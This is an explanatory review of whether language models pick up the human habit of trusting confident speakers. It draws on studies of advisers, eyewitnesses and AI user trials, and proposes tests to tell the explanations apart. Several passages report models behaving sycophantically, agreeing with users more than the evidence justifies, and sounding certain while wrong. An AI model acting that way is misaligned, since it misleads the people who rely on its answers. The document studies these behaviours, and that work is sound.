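# Whether language models inherit the human confidence heuristic from their training text

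## What the confidence heuristic is and what inheriting it would mean

The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking a speaker's expressed confidence as a sign that the speaker is right or knowledgeable. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) introduces it with the example of two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and found one much better, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably argue for her choice more firmly than Ben argues for his, and it is in Ben's interest to go along with her, even if she never mentions her sister. A heuristic, in Herbert Simon's 1957 sense, is a quick rule of thumb that doesn't guarantee the best result.

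Thomas and McFadyen set out the confidence heuristic in 1995 as a mathematical theory of how people with shared goals pool what they know. Price et al. (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, arrived at the same idea through the study of financial advice, and described it as listeners' assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is more often right.

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote. That text is full of people sounding sure or unsure and of other people believing or doubting them, so a model could pick up the heuristic from it. Pulford and colleagues found that the heuristic worked about as well over instant messaging as in person. This suggests that people convey confidence mostly through words, and that a model would not need faces or voices to learn the heuristic.

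### Markers, plain statements and calibration

An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that shows how sure a speaker is or where a claim comes from. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) classified these markers in *Navigating the Grey Area*, and much later work on language models uses the same categories. Strengtheners mark certainty. Most are boosters, such as "I'm certain" or "undoubtedly", which express it directly. Others are factive verbs, such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. For example, "She realizes the shop is shut" makes sense only if the shop is shut. Weakeners, or hedges, such as "maybe" and "I think", mark uncertainty. Phrases that indicate a source can be either, since "Wikipedia says" strengthens a claim and "I heard" mostly weakens it.

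A plain statement is a claim with no marker. Someone who says "the shop is shut" already sounds fairly sure, so plain statements aren't a neutral midpoint between hedged and strengthened ones. If a model follows "it's definitely shut" more often than "maybe it's shut", the strengthener could be making it more likely to follow the claim, or the hedge could be making it less likely. An experiment can tell which only if it also tests the plain version.

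Calibration is the match between how confident a source is and how often it is right. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) quotes earlier work by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues that describes good calibration as "being confident when right and unconfident when wrong". Calibration is a property of the speaker, and a listener can't judge it from a confident phrase alone. Two people can say "definitely" equally often, one mostly when she knows and the other out of habit.

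### When confidence is evidence

It makes sense for Ben to defer to Ava because they want the same thing and she is firmer when she knows more. Pulford and colleagues contrast her with a used-car dealer who announces that a car is good for another five years. The dealer may well know more than the customer, but their interests differ, so the customer has little reason to be persuaded.

Honest speakers can mislead too. According to *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, experts on complicated subjects such as climate change may hold back while people with a superficial grasp sound convinced. *Does interaction matter?* found that going with the more confident of two people matched the accuracy of a discussion between them only when they were about equally reliable.

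Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a given speaker's confidence is worth. In odds form it reads:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{confident wording})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{confident wording})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{confident wording}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{confident wording}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

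The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often the speaker sounds sure when she is right with how often she sounds sure when she is wrong, and it is the only term that depends on her wording.

Suppose a speaker makes 100 claims, 50 right and 50 wrong. Before hearing how she words a claim, a listener should give it a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. She sounds sure in 30 of her right claims (60%) and 15 of her wrong ones (30%), and hedges the rest. When she sounds sure, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the listener should believe the claim with probability 0.67. This matches the count, since 30 of her 45 sure-sounding claims are right. When she hedges, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and the probability should drop to 0.36, since 20 of her 55 hedged claims are right.

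Suppose that another speaker, also right half the time, sounds sure in 60% of cases whether he is right or wrong. His ratio is 1, so his confidence carries no information about whether he is right, and a listener's belief should stay at 0.5. A listener who goes to 0.67 anyway has a bias of 17 percentage points.

The listener responds the same way to both speakers, but this is reasonable with only one of them. We therefore can't tell whether someone went wrong from how far they changed their mind unless we also have facts about the speaker. The car dealer likewise sounds sure whatever the state of the car, so his ratio is close to 1.

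Prior knowledge also matters a good deal. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. If the speaker sounds sure, and does so twice as often when right as when wrong, that ratio of 2 raises the chance to just under 10%. Reaching even odds would take a ratio of 19, which few people have. So if the word "definitely" makes a model abandon an answer it held with 95% probability, there is strong reason to suspect that it gives confidence too much weight. If it barely favored that answer, a small and reasonable update would be enough to change it.

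### Two habits a model could pick up

Developers first train a base model only to predict text. They then turn it into an assistant through alignment training, which tunes it on instructions, human preferences or other rewards. In one common form, human raters compare answers, a reward model learns from their comparisons to score answers, and those scores guide the assistant's training. The assistant could therefore pick up the confidence heuristic from the text or from the raters. If raters favour answers without hedges, the reward model will tend to score such answers higher.

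However, the raters most directly shape how the assistant itself talks, which is separate from whose claims it accepts. A model can give more weight to confident speakers, meaning that its answers move further toward a claim when the claim is stated firmly, and it can also sound confident itself. Neither habit implies the other, but evidence for one is often presented as proof of the other.

Much of the research on models and confidence concerns how confident models sound. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), for instance, applies the same vocabulary of strengtheners and weakeners to phrases that models write themselves. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Only 2.1% were outright assertive, so most of the apparent certainty came from plain statements. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. By the formula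 above, an unhedged answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.18, which should move a reader who starts at 0.5 only to 0.54.

Training text can improve on this. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic text that marked claims as confident or uncertain with explicit symbols. In models with about 350 million parameters or more, their own uncertainty symbols predicted less accurate output, but in a 56-million-parameter model the symbols did not predict accuracy. This result concerns the calibration of a model's own claims and doesn't show how the same model would respond to someone else's "maybe".

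Engineers who need models both to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence of others have had to train these abilities separately. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), several copies of a model argue toward an answer, and each attaches a confidence score from 0 to 10. One round of training rewards scores that match accuracy. Another teaches the copies to use each other's scores, because being able to give a good score did not guarantee being able to use one.

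### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a model answers a question correctly on its own but switches to a wrong answer, X, when the prompt includes "It is definitely X." It switches less often when the prompt includes "It may be X" instead. This looks like the confidence heuristic, but at least four explanations fit this behavior.

The model may have learned a valid cue. If firm claims in its training text are right more often than hedged ones, learning to predict that text could teach the model to associate firmness with accuracy. Its response to "definitely" would then be no more a fault than Ben's response to Ava.

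The model may instead overuse the cue, as the listener at 0.67 does with the uninformative speaker. Showing this requires a standard for how far the model should move, and few such standards exist. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how far models shifted their probabilities after reading a new sentence, but its dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should shift them, so Jhang does not claim that the models moved too much or too little. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by asking the model to state how likely an outcome is, how likely the evidence would be if the outcome held and if it did not, and then how likely the outcome is given the evidence. Bayes' rule shows whether the last number follows from the earlier ones. ("Belief" here means only a probability the model states, not an inner state.) The method could also be used to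 study confident wording, but a model that greatly underestimates the share of confident-sounding people who are wrong would still pass as consistent.

A model may also simply imitate, continuing text the way such text usually continues, without estimating whether anyone is right. Zhou and colleagues inserted fifty different markers into trivia prompts, such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's…", and let the model finish the sentence. GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after weakeners such as "I think" and 40% after strengtheners such as "I'm sure", the reverse of what one would expect if it took certainty as a sign of knowledge. They suggest that the model mimics ordinary usage, since on question-and-answer websites the person who writes "I'm sure" is often the one asking. Unlike in Ben's situation, the prompt contains no claim to believe or reject, only a half-sentence to complete,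 so the result bears on imitation much more than on whether models give confident claims more credit.

Last, the model may be sycophantic, agreeing with a user more than the evidence in the user's statement justifies. Alignment training gives some reason to expect this, because people tend to rate answers higher when the answers agree with them. A user who sounds sure may seem to want agreement more, and so get more of it, without the model treating the claim as more likely to be true. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that approval explains less of this than researchers usually suppose, and that much apparent sycophancy is a general readiness to revise answers based on whatever the prompt contains.

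A model has inherited the human confidence heuristic if it treats firm wording as a sign that the speaker is right and learned to do so from text that people wrote. A model can meet this definition without overusing the heuristic, because the human habit is often sensible too. Imitation and compliance don't count, even when the behaviour looks similar.

### Tests that tell them apart

Four tests help: wording one claim in all three ways, giving the model the speaker's record, comparing a base model with its tuned version, and changing the training text. The table gives rough predictions for the gap, which is how much further a model moves toward a firm claim than toward a hedged one. A real model may mix several of these.

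| Explanation | Firm, plain and hedged versions of one claim | Record shows that wording is uninformative | Base model | Changed training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid cue | Firm above plain above hedged, by about the right amount | Gap closes | Gap present | Gap tracks how often firm claims are right |
| Overused cue | Same order, gap too wide | Gap shrinks but remains | Gap present, if text is the source | Gap exceeds what firm claims' accuracy justifies |
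| Imitation | Any order, even hedged above firm | Gap remains | Gap present | Gap tracks which words occur together |
| Compliance | Gap widest when the user is the speaker | Gap remains for the user | Gap small or absent | Little change |

Comparing wordings is informative only if everything else in the claim stays the same. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated causal puzzles, and each switched to its opponent's answer more often when the opponent stated higher confidence. But confident opponents may also have had better arguments, and the experiment could not separate the two effects. Du, Kümpel and colleagues, in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), avoid this problem by pairing the same facts with 17 types of phrasing. They report a context-following rate, which is the share of answers that match the claim in the prompt, counting only answers that match either that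 claim or the model's prior knowledge. If 40 answers out of 100 match the prompt, 50 match prior knowledge and 10 match neither, the rate is 40/90, or 44%. They also ask each question in both directions, because models can be biased toward "no" whatever the content, and that bias would otherwise look like an effect of wording.

To detect compliance, an experimenter also has to vary who is speaking. Atwell and colleagues compared prompts containing no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's opinion, and counted only the extra shift caused by the user's opinion as sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues also varied the audience, telling four frontier models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers toward it by about the same amount in both cases, which is hard to explain purely as an attempt to please the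 user, at least for factual questions.

The cleanest test of whether a model overuses confidence is to give it the speaker's track record. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, argue that people treat confidence as a valid cue only until they learn how well it matches a speaker's accuracy. A model that has learned a valid cue should do the same. The record must give separate counts of how often the speaker sounded sure when right and when wrong, as in the worked example. An overall figure such as "This source was right 90% of the time" raises the starting probability but doesn't change the likelihood ratio.

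Models respond to stated records of the simpler kind. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that a speaker's record moved three models more than a professor's title did, and that a poor record could cancel the title's advantage. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a false claim more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. But some models can recognize the better record without using it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) described two sources that contradict each other, swapped the sources' histories, and measured how often the model changed sides. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B could both say almost without error which source had the better history, but swapping the histories changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points and Qwen3.8-27B's by zero. So if a confidence effect survives a bad record, researchers need to check whether the model uses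 records at all before they conclude that it overuses confidence.

Researchers usually investigate where the habit comes from by comparing base and tuned models. On its own, this comparison can mislead, because tuning may bring out a tendency that the base model already had. To separate the two influences, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the instruction data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, so that each base model received both kinds of tuning. They repeated everything with three random seeds and scored 32 cognitive biases by subtracting a model's response to a neutral prompt from its response to a matched prompt with a biasing element added. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same tuning data did. Tuning still had an effect. On one measure of belief bias, the models' original tuning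 had taken T5 from -0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to -0.32. The biases include framing, anchoring and loss aversion, but the study did not measure the effect of confident wording, so it only gives a reason to look first at the training text for the source of that habit.

The most direct test is to change the training text. Linguists already do this and call it controlled rearing. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) describes it as training models on manageable amounts of systematically altered text to see which cues they learn from. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) uses it to study a question of grammar. To study the confidence heuristic, one would train otherwise identical models on texts in which firm claims are right more often than hedged ones,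 equally often, or less often, and then see whether the models' response to firm wording changes accordingly.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, ran something close to this, with meaningless tags in place of "definitely" and "maybe". They tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about which famous person a made-up name stood for, mixed with questions and answers about those names. Statements with one random six-letter tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with another never did. They then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, but without questions to check them against. The model learned more from those with the reliable tag, and the difference grew with the tag's reliability in the earlier data. Since the tags were random strings, the model can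 only have learned which one was reliable from the text.

The effect was small. When asked directly whom a name stood for, the model did better with statements under a tag it had never seen than with those under the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. The experiment also concerns what a model absorbs from documents during training, which may differ from how it treats a claim in a prompt. Still, it makes the valid-cue explanation plausible, because ordinary training on text was enough to teach a model which kind of statement to rely on.

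## How people judge confident speakers

When people have no other information, they tend to follow the speaker who sounds surer. But if they catch that speaker in a mistake, they may trust him less than someone who hesitated. Psychologists have learned a good deal about when each happens, mostly by studying financial advisers, eyewitnesses and people who guess weights from photographs.

### Preferring the bolder adviser

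Price et al. asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, each of whom estimated how likely several stocks were to go up. One adviser gave moderate estimates and was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave extreme estimates and was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

Sah and colleagues, who later tried to explain this result, report that the two advisers always agreed on which way a stock would move, but the extreme adviser expressed 15 percentage points more confidence. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the extreme one gave it 80%. Both got the direction right for 18 of the 24 stocks, and the students saw how the stocks turned out.

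The two advisers therefore had identical records on direction, but the students judged them differently. In the second and third experiments, an adviser's confidence affected how much the students thought he knew. In the third, it also affected how often they thought he had picked the right direction. Both impressions were related to which adviser they preferred. Price et al. built the confidence heuristic into a quantitative model that captures the basic pattern of their results. On this account, people draw conclusions about an adviser from his confidence rather than simply enjoying it, and the students kept doing so even with contrary evidence in front of them.

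Price et al. also suggested that the students may have found the extreme adviser's forecasts easier to tell apart. An overconfident adviser can look good when people judge him one forecast at a time. Suppose two advisers make forecasts about the same 24 stocks, one always saying 75% and the other always saying 90%, and both are right 18 times. The first is perfectly calibrated, but the second is closer to the outcome on each of the 18 stocks they get right, so someone watching stock by stock sees him do better three times out of four. A common way to score such forecasts is to average the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the forecast event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The first adviser scores 0.1875 and the second scores 0.21, so the overconfident adviser is only slightly worse. A student could prefer him without misjudging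 his knowledge very badly.

### What a mistake costs

Witnesses who sound sure also start with an advantage, but they can lose it by making a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues showed this in two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), which Jarrett describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. In two versions the key witness made no visible mistake, and students found her more credible if she was absolutely sure than if she admitted doubt. In the other two she wrongly said that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said, and students found her more credible if she had admitted doubt. Students were as likely to give a guilty verdict when a prosecution witness made the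 mistake but had admitted doubt as when she was confident and made no mistake.

In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. The participants believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. After that, the participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

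Both witnesses had made a mistake about something other than the accident. The mistakes gave little direct reason to prefer either account, but they were evidence of how far each witness's confidence could be trusted. One witness had been sure of something false. The other had also been wrong but had expressed doubt, and even a well-calibrated person is sometimes wrong when unsure. By Bayes' rule, a confident error lowers the likelihood ratio that a listener should attach to that witness's next "I'm certain", so it was reasonable for the participants to change their minds.

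In a follow-up, MacCoun and colleagues again had people choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. Their view is that people trust confidence only until they can check it, which they call the "presumption of calibration". When nobody can check, this predicts the same behavior as the confidence heuristic. When listeners have evidence about the speaker, people using the heuristic would still follow the more confident speaker, while people presuming calibration would stop relying on confidence.

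The students in the stock experiments had such evidence and kept preferring the overconfident adviser, which seems to favor the shortcut. But they had to keep track of 24 outcomes, while the people judging witnesses only had to notice one plain mistake. The results may differ because the advisers took more work to check.

### Guessing weights with an adviser

Sah and colleagues tested this with a task in which accurate answers improved people's chances of winning $100. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants spread their confidence over 14 ten-pound intervals, from 90 to 230 pounds. An adviser then named one interval and said how confident he was in it, and participants could revise their estimates. The researchers told participants that the adviser had better information because he had seen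 full-body pictures.

The fictional adviser came in four versions. He was either confident (95% on average) or hesitant (30% on average), and either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about each by two to four intervals. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. For the last five, every adviser gave correct advice without stating his confidence, and participants no longer learned the true weights.

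The researchers measured the adviser's standing in two ways. Credibility was the average of six ratings on a five-point scale, for statements such as "I trusted my advisor". Persuasiveness was how far participants moved toward the advice:

$$\text{persuasiveness}=\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{initial estimate}|}{|\text{adviser's recommendation}-\text{initial estimate}|}$$

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, is advised 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of a possible 20 pounds, for a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a score of 1 usually means the participant adopted it completely.

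The credibility ratings followed the same pattern as in the witness studies. The confident adviser was rated more credible than the hesitant one when both were always right (4.00 versus 3.67), but less credible when both were always wrong (2.23 versus 2.84). Persuasiveness depended on accuracy (0.84 for right advisers and 0.54 for wrong ones), and confidence had no reliable effect on it.

The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied how easily participants could check the adviser. One group heard after each photograph how close he had been, a second never found out, and a third could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows how persuasive the adviser was in each group.

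| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |
| One lottery ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |

People who got no feedback moved their estimates almost all the way to the confident adviser's, whether or not he was right, because they had no way to tell.

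Participants were more cautious in rating advisers than in following their advice. Without feedback, confident advisers scored 3.54 for credibility and hesitant ones 3.20, a fairly small gap. A confident adviser who was always right scored 4.41 when participants could see that he was right and only 3.54 when they couldn't, yet he was about equally persuasive in both cases (0.84 and 0.89). Asking people how much they trust a speaker can therefore miss much of the effect of confidence, and the same may be true of asking a model.

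When people had to pay for feedback, they checked the confident adviser less than the hesitant one. On average, they bought feedback 0.63 times out of five if the adviser was confident and 1.58 times if he was hesitant. Only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. This seems backwards, because someone who is about to move three-quarters of the way to an adviser's number has more to lose if the adviser is unreliable than someone who will move half as far.

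Among people who bought no feedback, persuasiveness was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for hesitant ones. Among those who bought some, it was 0.67 and 0.68, respectively. Because participants chose whether to buy feedback, the buyers may have been warier from the start, so this difference does not establish that checking reduced their reliance on the heuristic.

Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons why the stock experiments came out differently even though the students in them got feedback. Those students made no forecasts of their own and seem to have had no money at stake, so they may not have paid much attention to the outcomes. Their two advisers were equally accurate. The advisers' confidence also differed by only 15 points, compared with 65 points in the weight task, so the students may not have noticed that one was overconfident.

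### Missing mild overconfidence

If that last suggestion is right, people should notice flagrant overconfidence but miss milder cases. Stanciu and Fiser (2022) tested a similar prediction in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*. They also pointed out a weakness in the weight task. Its advisers were always right or always wrong, so participants who had worked this out gained nothing by paying attention to how confident an adviser was about each photograph.

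In their experiment, 60 people watched two fictional players guess, over 120 rounds, which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien. Each player used a slider to give an answer and show how sure he was, and then the correct answer appeared. Every 30 rounds, participants also saw how many answers each player had got right and how confident he had been on average. They then placed 60 bets of their own. The two players disagreed on every bet, and participants could see only the players' answers and confidence, not the pictures.

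Half of the participants saw a calibrated player alongside an underconfident one who was right equally often. To bet well, they should have added about 15 points to the underconfident player's confidence before comparing the two. The other half saw a calibrated player alongside an overconfident one, and should have subtracted about 15 points from the overconfident player's confidence. On average, neither group made these adjustments. Participants in the first group were about equally likely to follow either player when the calibrated one was 4 points less confident, so they adjusted slightly in the wrong direction. Participants in the second group were equally likely to follow either player when the two were about equally confident, although this point varied a lot between people.

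Participants did learn about the players. When two players were equally confident on average but one was right more often, participants gave the more accurate one an advantage of 13 points, close to the ideal 15. But they took inflated or deflated confidence more or less at face value, even though correcting for it only required adding or subtracting a constant.

Each of the main comparisons had only about 25 people, so this result needs replicating, as Stanciu and Fiser say. They also found signs that calibration mattered a little, since the more confident player had extra influence when he was calibrated but not when he was overconfident.

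The participants' own confidence closely followed that of the player they had chosen, and hardly changed with how sure the other player was of the opposite answer. A listener who behaves like this will repeat a confident claim about as confidently as he heard it, even if someone equally confident has just denied it.

### Confidence in writing

The weight task is further evidence that people use the heuristic even when they can't hear or see the adviser, since participants read the advice on a screen and the adviser's confidence was shown only as a percentage. Sah and colleagues also cite 2005 work by Van Swol and Sniezek, in which written expressions of confidence were the most important influence on people taking advice, even when they met the adviser face to face.

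In an instant-messaging experiment by Pulford and colleagues, 39 pairs of students had to decide which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. One member of each pair saw a target that made the answer fairly clear, and the other saw one midway between the two shapes. Some pairs talked in person and others typed. The member with strong evidence persuaded the partner on about 85% of trials and the member with weak evidence on about 10%, with no significant difference between talking and typing.

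However, the researchers varied how good each person's evidence was and let people word their messages freely. The typed conversations were very short and usually didn't mention confidence. The pairs mostly reached agreement because the person with strong evidence suggested an answer first, which happened on 73% of trials across both kinds of conversation. People who more often suggested an answer first were also more persuasive when their evidence was weak. So the experiment shows that people can tell from text who knows more, but they probably relied partly on who answered first, which a word such as "definitely" in a document doesn't indicate.

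The user study in *Relying on the Unreliable* is better evidence for the effect of the words themselves. Researchers asked 25 people to imagine working with an AI agent called Marvin on 106 difficult questions about capital cities. Participants saw only the beginning of Marvin's answer, such as "I'm certain it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on nearly 90% of answers with strengtheners, nearly 90% of plain statements, and about 10% of answers with weakeners.

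In this study, the effect came almost entirely from hedging. Compared with a plain answer, "I'm certain" raised acceptance of Marvin's statements little or not at all, while "maybe" lowered it by about 80 percentage points. People already accepted 90% of his plain statements, however, so a strengthener had little room to raise acceptance further. A harder choice might have shown a benefit. People may also respond differently to an AI agent than to another person.

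Three new groups of 25 then answered 50 questions each and learned after every question whether they had chosen well. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. For one group, Marvin's wording always matched his accuracy, and after about 20 questions people relied on 99% of his strengthened answers and about 1% of his hedged ones. For a second group, five of his strengthened answers to the first 20 questions were wrong. Only 66% of his strengthened answers to those questions were right, but people relied on 81% of them.

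For the remaining 30 questions Marvin's wording was accurate again, but this group averaged only 86%. A third group, which had instead seen him hedge five correct answers, averaged 98% on the same questions. Like the witness studies, the difference suggests that confident mistakes do more lasting harm than needless hedging. The experiment also shows that people react slowly when mistakes are mixed in with correct answers, since they kept relying on most of Marvin's confident claims while he was misleading them.

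In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave a similar task to bilingual people, 45 per language, who saw half of the questions in English and half in French, German or Japanese. In English, participants relied on statements with strengtheners 66% of the time, well below the earlier 90%, so the 90% figure shouldn't be taken as a constant of human psychology. They relied even more on plain statements, which supports the idea that hedges lower reliance more than strengtheners raise it.

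People relied on 79% of strengtheners in Japanese but 55% in French. They were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more routinely, so a hedge in Japanese is weaker evidence of doubt, and listeners have reason to discount it. A model trained on Japanese text might therefore learn a different version of the confidence heuristic than one trained on English text.

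### Where the effect weakens or reverses

Confidence doesn't help every speaker equally, although not all of the reported exceptions have been replicated. In 2010, Karmarkar and Tormala reported that non-experts persuade people more when they sound certain, while experts persuade people more when they sound uncertain. A later replication was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data. Its 1,018 participants read a restaurant recommendation from an expert or a non-expert who expressed certainty or uncertainty. The researchers did not find the reversal between experts and non-experts.

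Certainty made experts more persuasive, with an effect size of d = 0.28, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. For non-experts, the effect was 0.10 and not statistically significant. The overall effect was 0.18, so if persuasion scores are roughly normally distributed, a random reader of the certain version would be more persuaded than a random reader of the uncertain one about 55% of the time. When the researchers also controlled for the reason the reviewer gave for being certain or uncertain, the effect was 0.25.

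These effects are small compared with the gap between 0.93 and 0.60 in the weight task, probably because readers of a restaurant recommendation have other things to consider, such as what the reviewer says about the food. People in the weight task had only a photograph, a number and a percentage. Sounding confident probably matters most when the listener has little else to judge by.

Some listeners count confidence against a speaker. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. People who did poorly saw high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to see it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation suggested that certainty was warranted. This held for financial advice, product performance and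 sports results. Forecasters also seemed more expert if their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, and this could be true even when the variation lowered their average confidence.

Other findings don't fit the idea that thoughtful people see through confidence. Price et al. found signs that people who enjoy thinking, as measured by a "need for cognition" questionnaire, had a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser. Pulford and colleagues found that the same trait had no significant effect on persuasion in their pairs. This may be because enjoying thinking is different from checking one's first impression.

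What the speaker is unsure about also matters. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons found that people thought less of advisers who said they weren't sure, but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range. A forecaster who firmly says there is a 60% chance of rain is confident about an uncertain event. "I'm not sure, maybe rain" expresses a similar expectation but makes the forecaster sound less competent. An experiment that treats both as hedges could therefore average two different responses.

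### How good a guide confidence is

Whether people are wrong to follow confident speakers depends on how often confident speakers are right. Jin, Verhaeghen and Rahnev (2022), in *Across-subject correlation between confidence and accuracy*, combined 213 datasets covering 9,132 people, who answered an average of about 500 questions each and rated their confidence in their answers. Within each dataset, they compared people's average confidence with their average accuracy, and found an overall correlation of 0.22.

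The relationship is real but weak. If both averages are roughly normally distributed, the more confident of two random people will be the more accurate one about 57% of the time. This rises to about 61% for memory tasks, where the correlation was 0.35, and falls to about 54% for perception tasks, where it was 0.13. The correlation was also higher when people chose from a few confidence levels (0.26) than when they used a continuous scale (0.08). Words such as "maybe" and "definitely" are more like a few levels than a continuous scale, so ordinary language may not lose much by being coarse, although these studies used rating scales, not words.

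Unlike the car dealer, the participants in these datasets also had no one to persuade, so in public, confidence may well be a worse guide to who is right than it was in the laboratory.

Comparing different people is also harder than comparing one person's claims with each other, because people differ in how confident they generally sound, and this obscures differences in what they know. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a 1984 study by Stephenson in which the correlation between confidence and accuracy within each person averaged 0.48, although they doubted whether such results would carry over to eyewitnesses. This figure isn't strictly comparable with 0.22, because it concerns single answers, while 0.22 concerns averages. Still, it suggests that a listener learns more from hearing one speaker say "definitely" about one thing and "maybe" about another than from comparing two speakers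 who each talk in their usual way.

Later evidence on eyewitnesses suggests that confidence can indicate accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017) concluded that a witness's first identification of a suspect is surprisingly accurate if she makes it with high confidence and the police have tested her memory properly. First identifications made with low confidence are error-prone. So in some settings, people are right to give a confident speaker a lot of credit.

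### The profile a model would have to match

A model that responded like the people in these experiments would accept firm and plain versions of a bare claim from an unknown speaker at similar rates, and the hedged version much less often. If adding "definitely" made the model far more likely to accept the claim, it would be responding to strengtheners in a way that the user studies didn't find in people. Wording should also matter less when the prompt contains other information relevant to the answer.

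A model that inherits the human heuristic should lose more trust in a speaker after a confident mistake than after a hesitant one. Once it can easily see how often a speaker is right, the speaker's confidence should have little further effect on its answers. If it can look things up, it should check confident sources less often than hesitant ones, which researchers could measure by counting its searches.

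Mild miscalibration is probably the most telling case for comparing models with people. People in the alien experiment adjusted well for how often a player was right but not for how much he overstated or understated his confidence. A model that read the same record and subtracted 15 points from the overconfident player's stated confidence would be a better judge than they were.

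## What training text teaches about confident wording

If a base model treats confidently worded claims as more likely to be true, it must have learned this from its training text. But the patterns in that text don't necessarily favor confident speakers, and the best-known study of them suggests that some favor tentative ones.

### How prediction could teach the link

At each point in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over a lot of text, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows a given context. The context includes words such as "definitely", so the model can reduce the penalty by using them if they help predict what comes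 next.

Suppose people on a forum answer yes-or-no questions, using "definitely" half the time and "maybe" the other half, and a moderator then posts the correct answer. The firm answers are right 80% of the time and the hedged ones 60%. A model that ignores the wording can do no better than give every answer a 70% chance of matching the moderator's, for an average log loss of 0.611. Using the wording lowers the loss to 0.587, so training pushes the model to give firm answers more weight. If the hedged answers were right 80% of the time and the firm ones 60%, using the wording would lower the loss by the same amount, and the model would learn to give hedged answers more weight. The reduction is only about 4% in either case, so a small model with a lot else to learn might not pick up the link at all.

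In training text, evidence about who was right is usually scattered across replies, corrections and other documents, and much of what follows a firm claim comes from the person who made it. Someone who writes "it's definitely the battery" will probably go on to discuss replacing the battery, while someone who writes "maybe it's the battery" may suggest the alternator two lines later. A model could learn from this that firm claims tend to go unchallenged in the next few sentences, even if they are no more often true than hedged ones. Given a firm claim in a prompt, it would then continue as though the claim were right. It would appear to be using the confidence heuristic when it was only imitating how people continue after making firm claims.

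Training doesn't reliably pull a model away from a misleading pattern and toward the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability a model assigned to the correct solution as a share of the total it assigned to that solution and every error the problem generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

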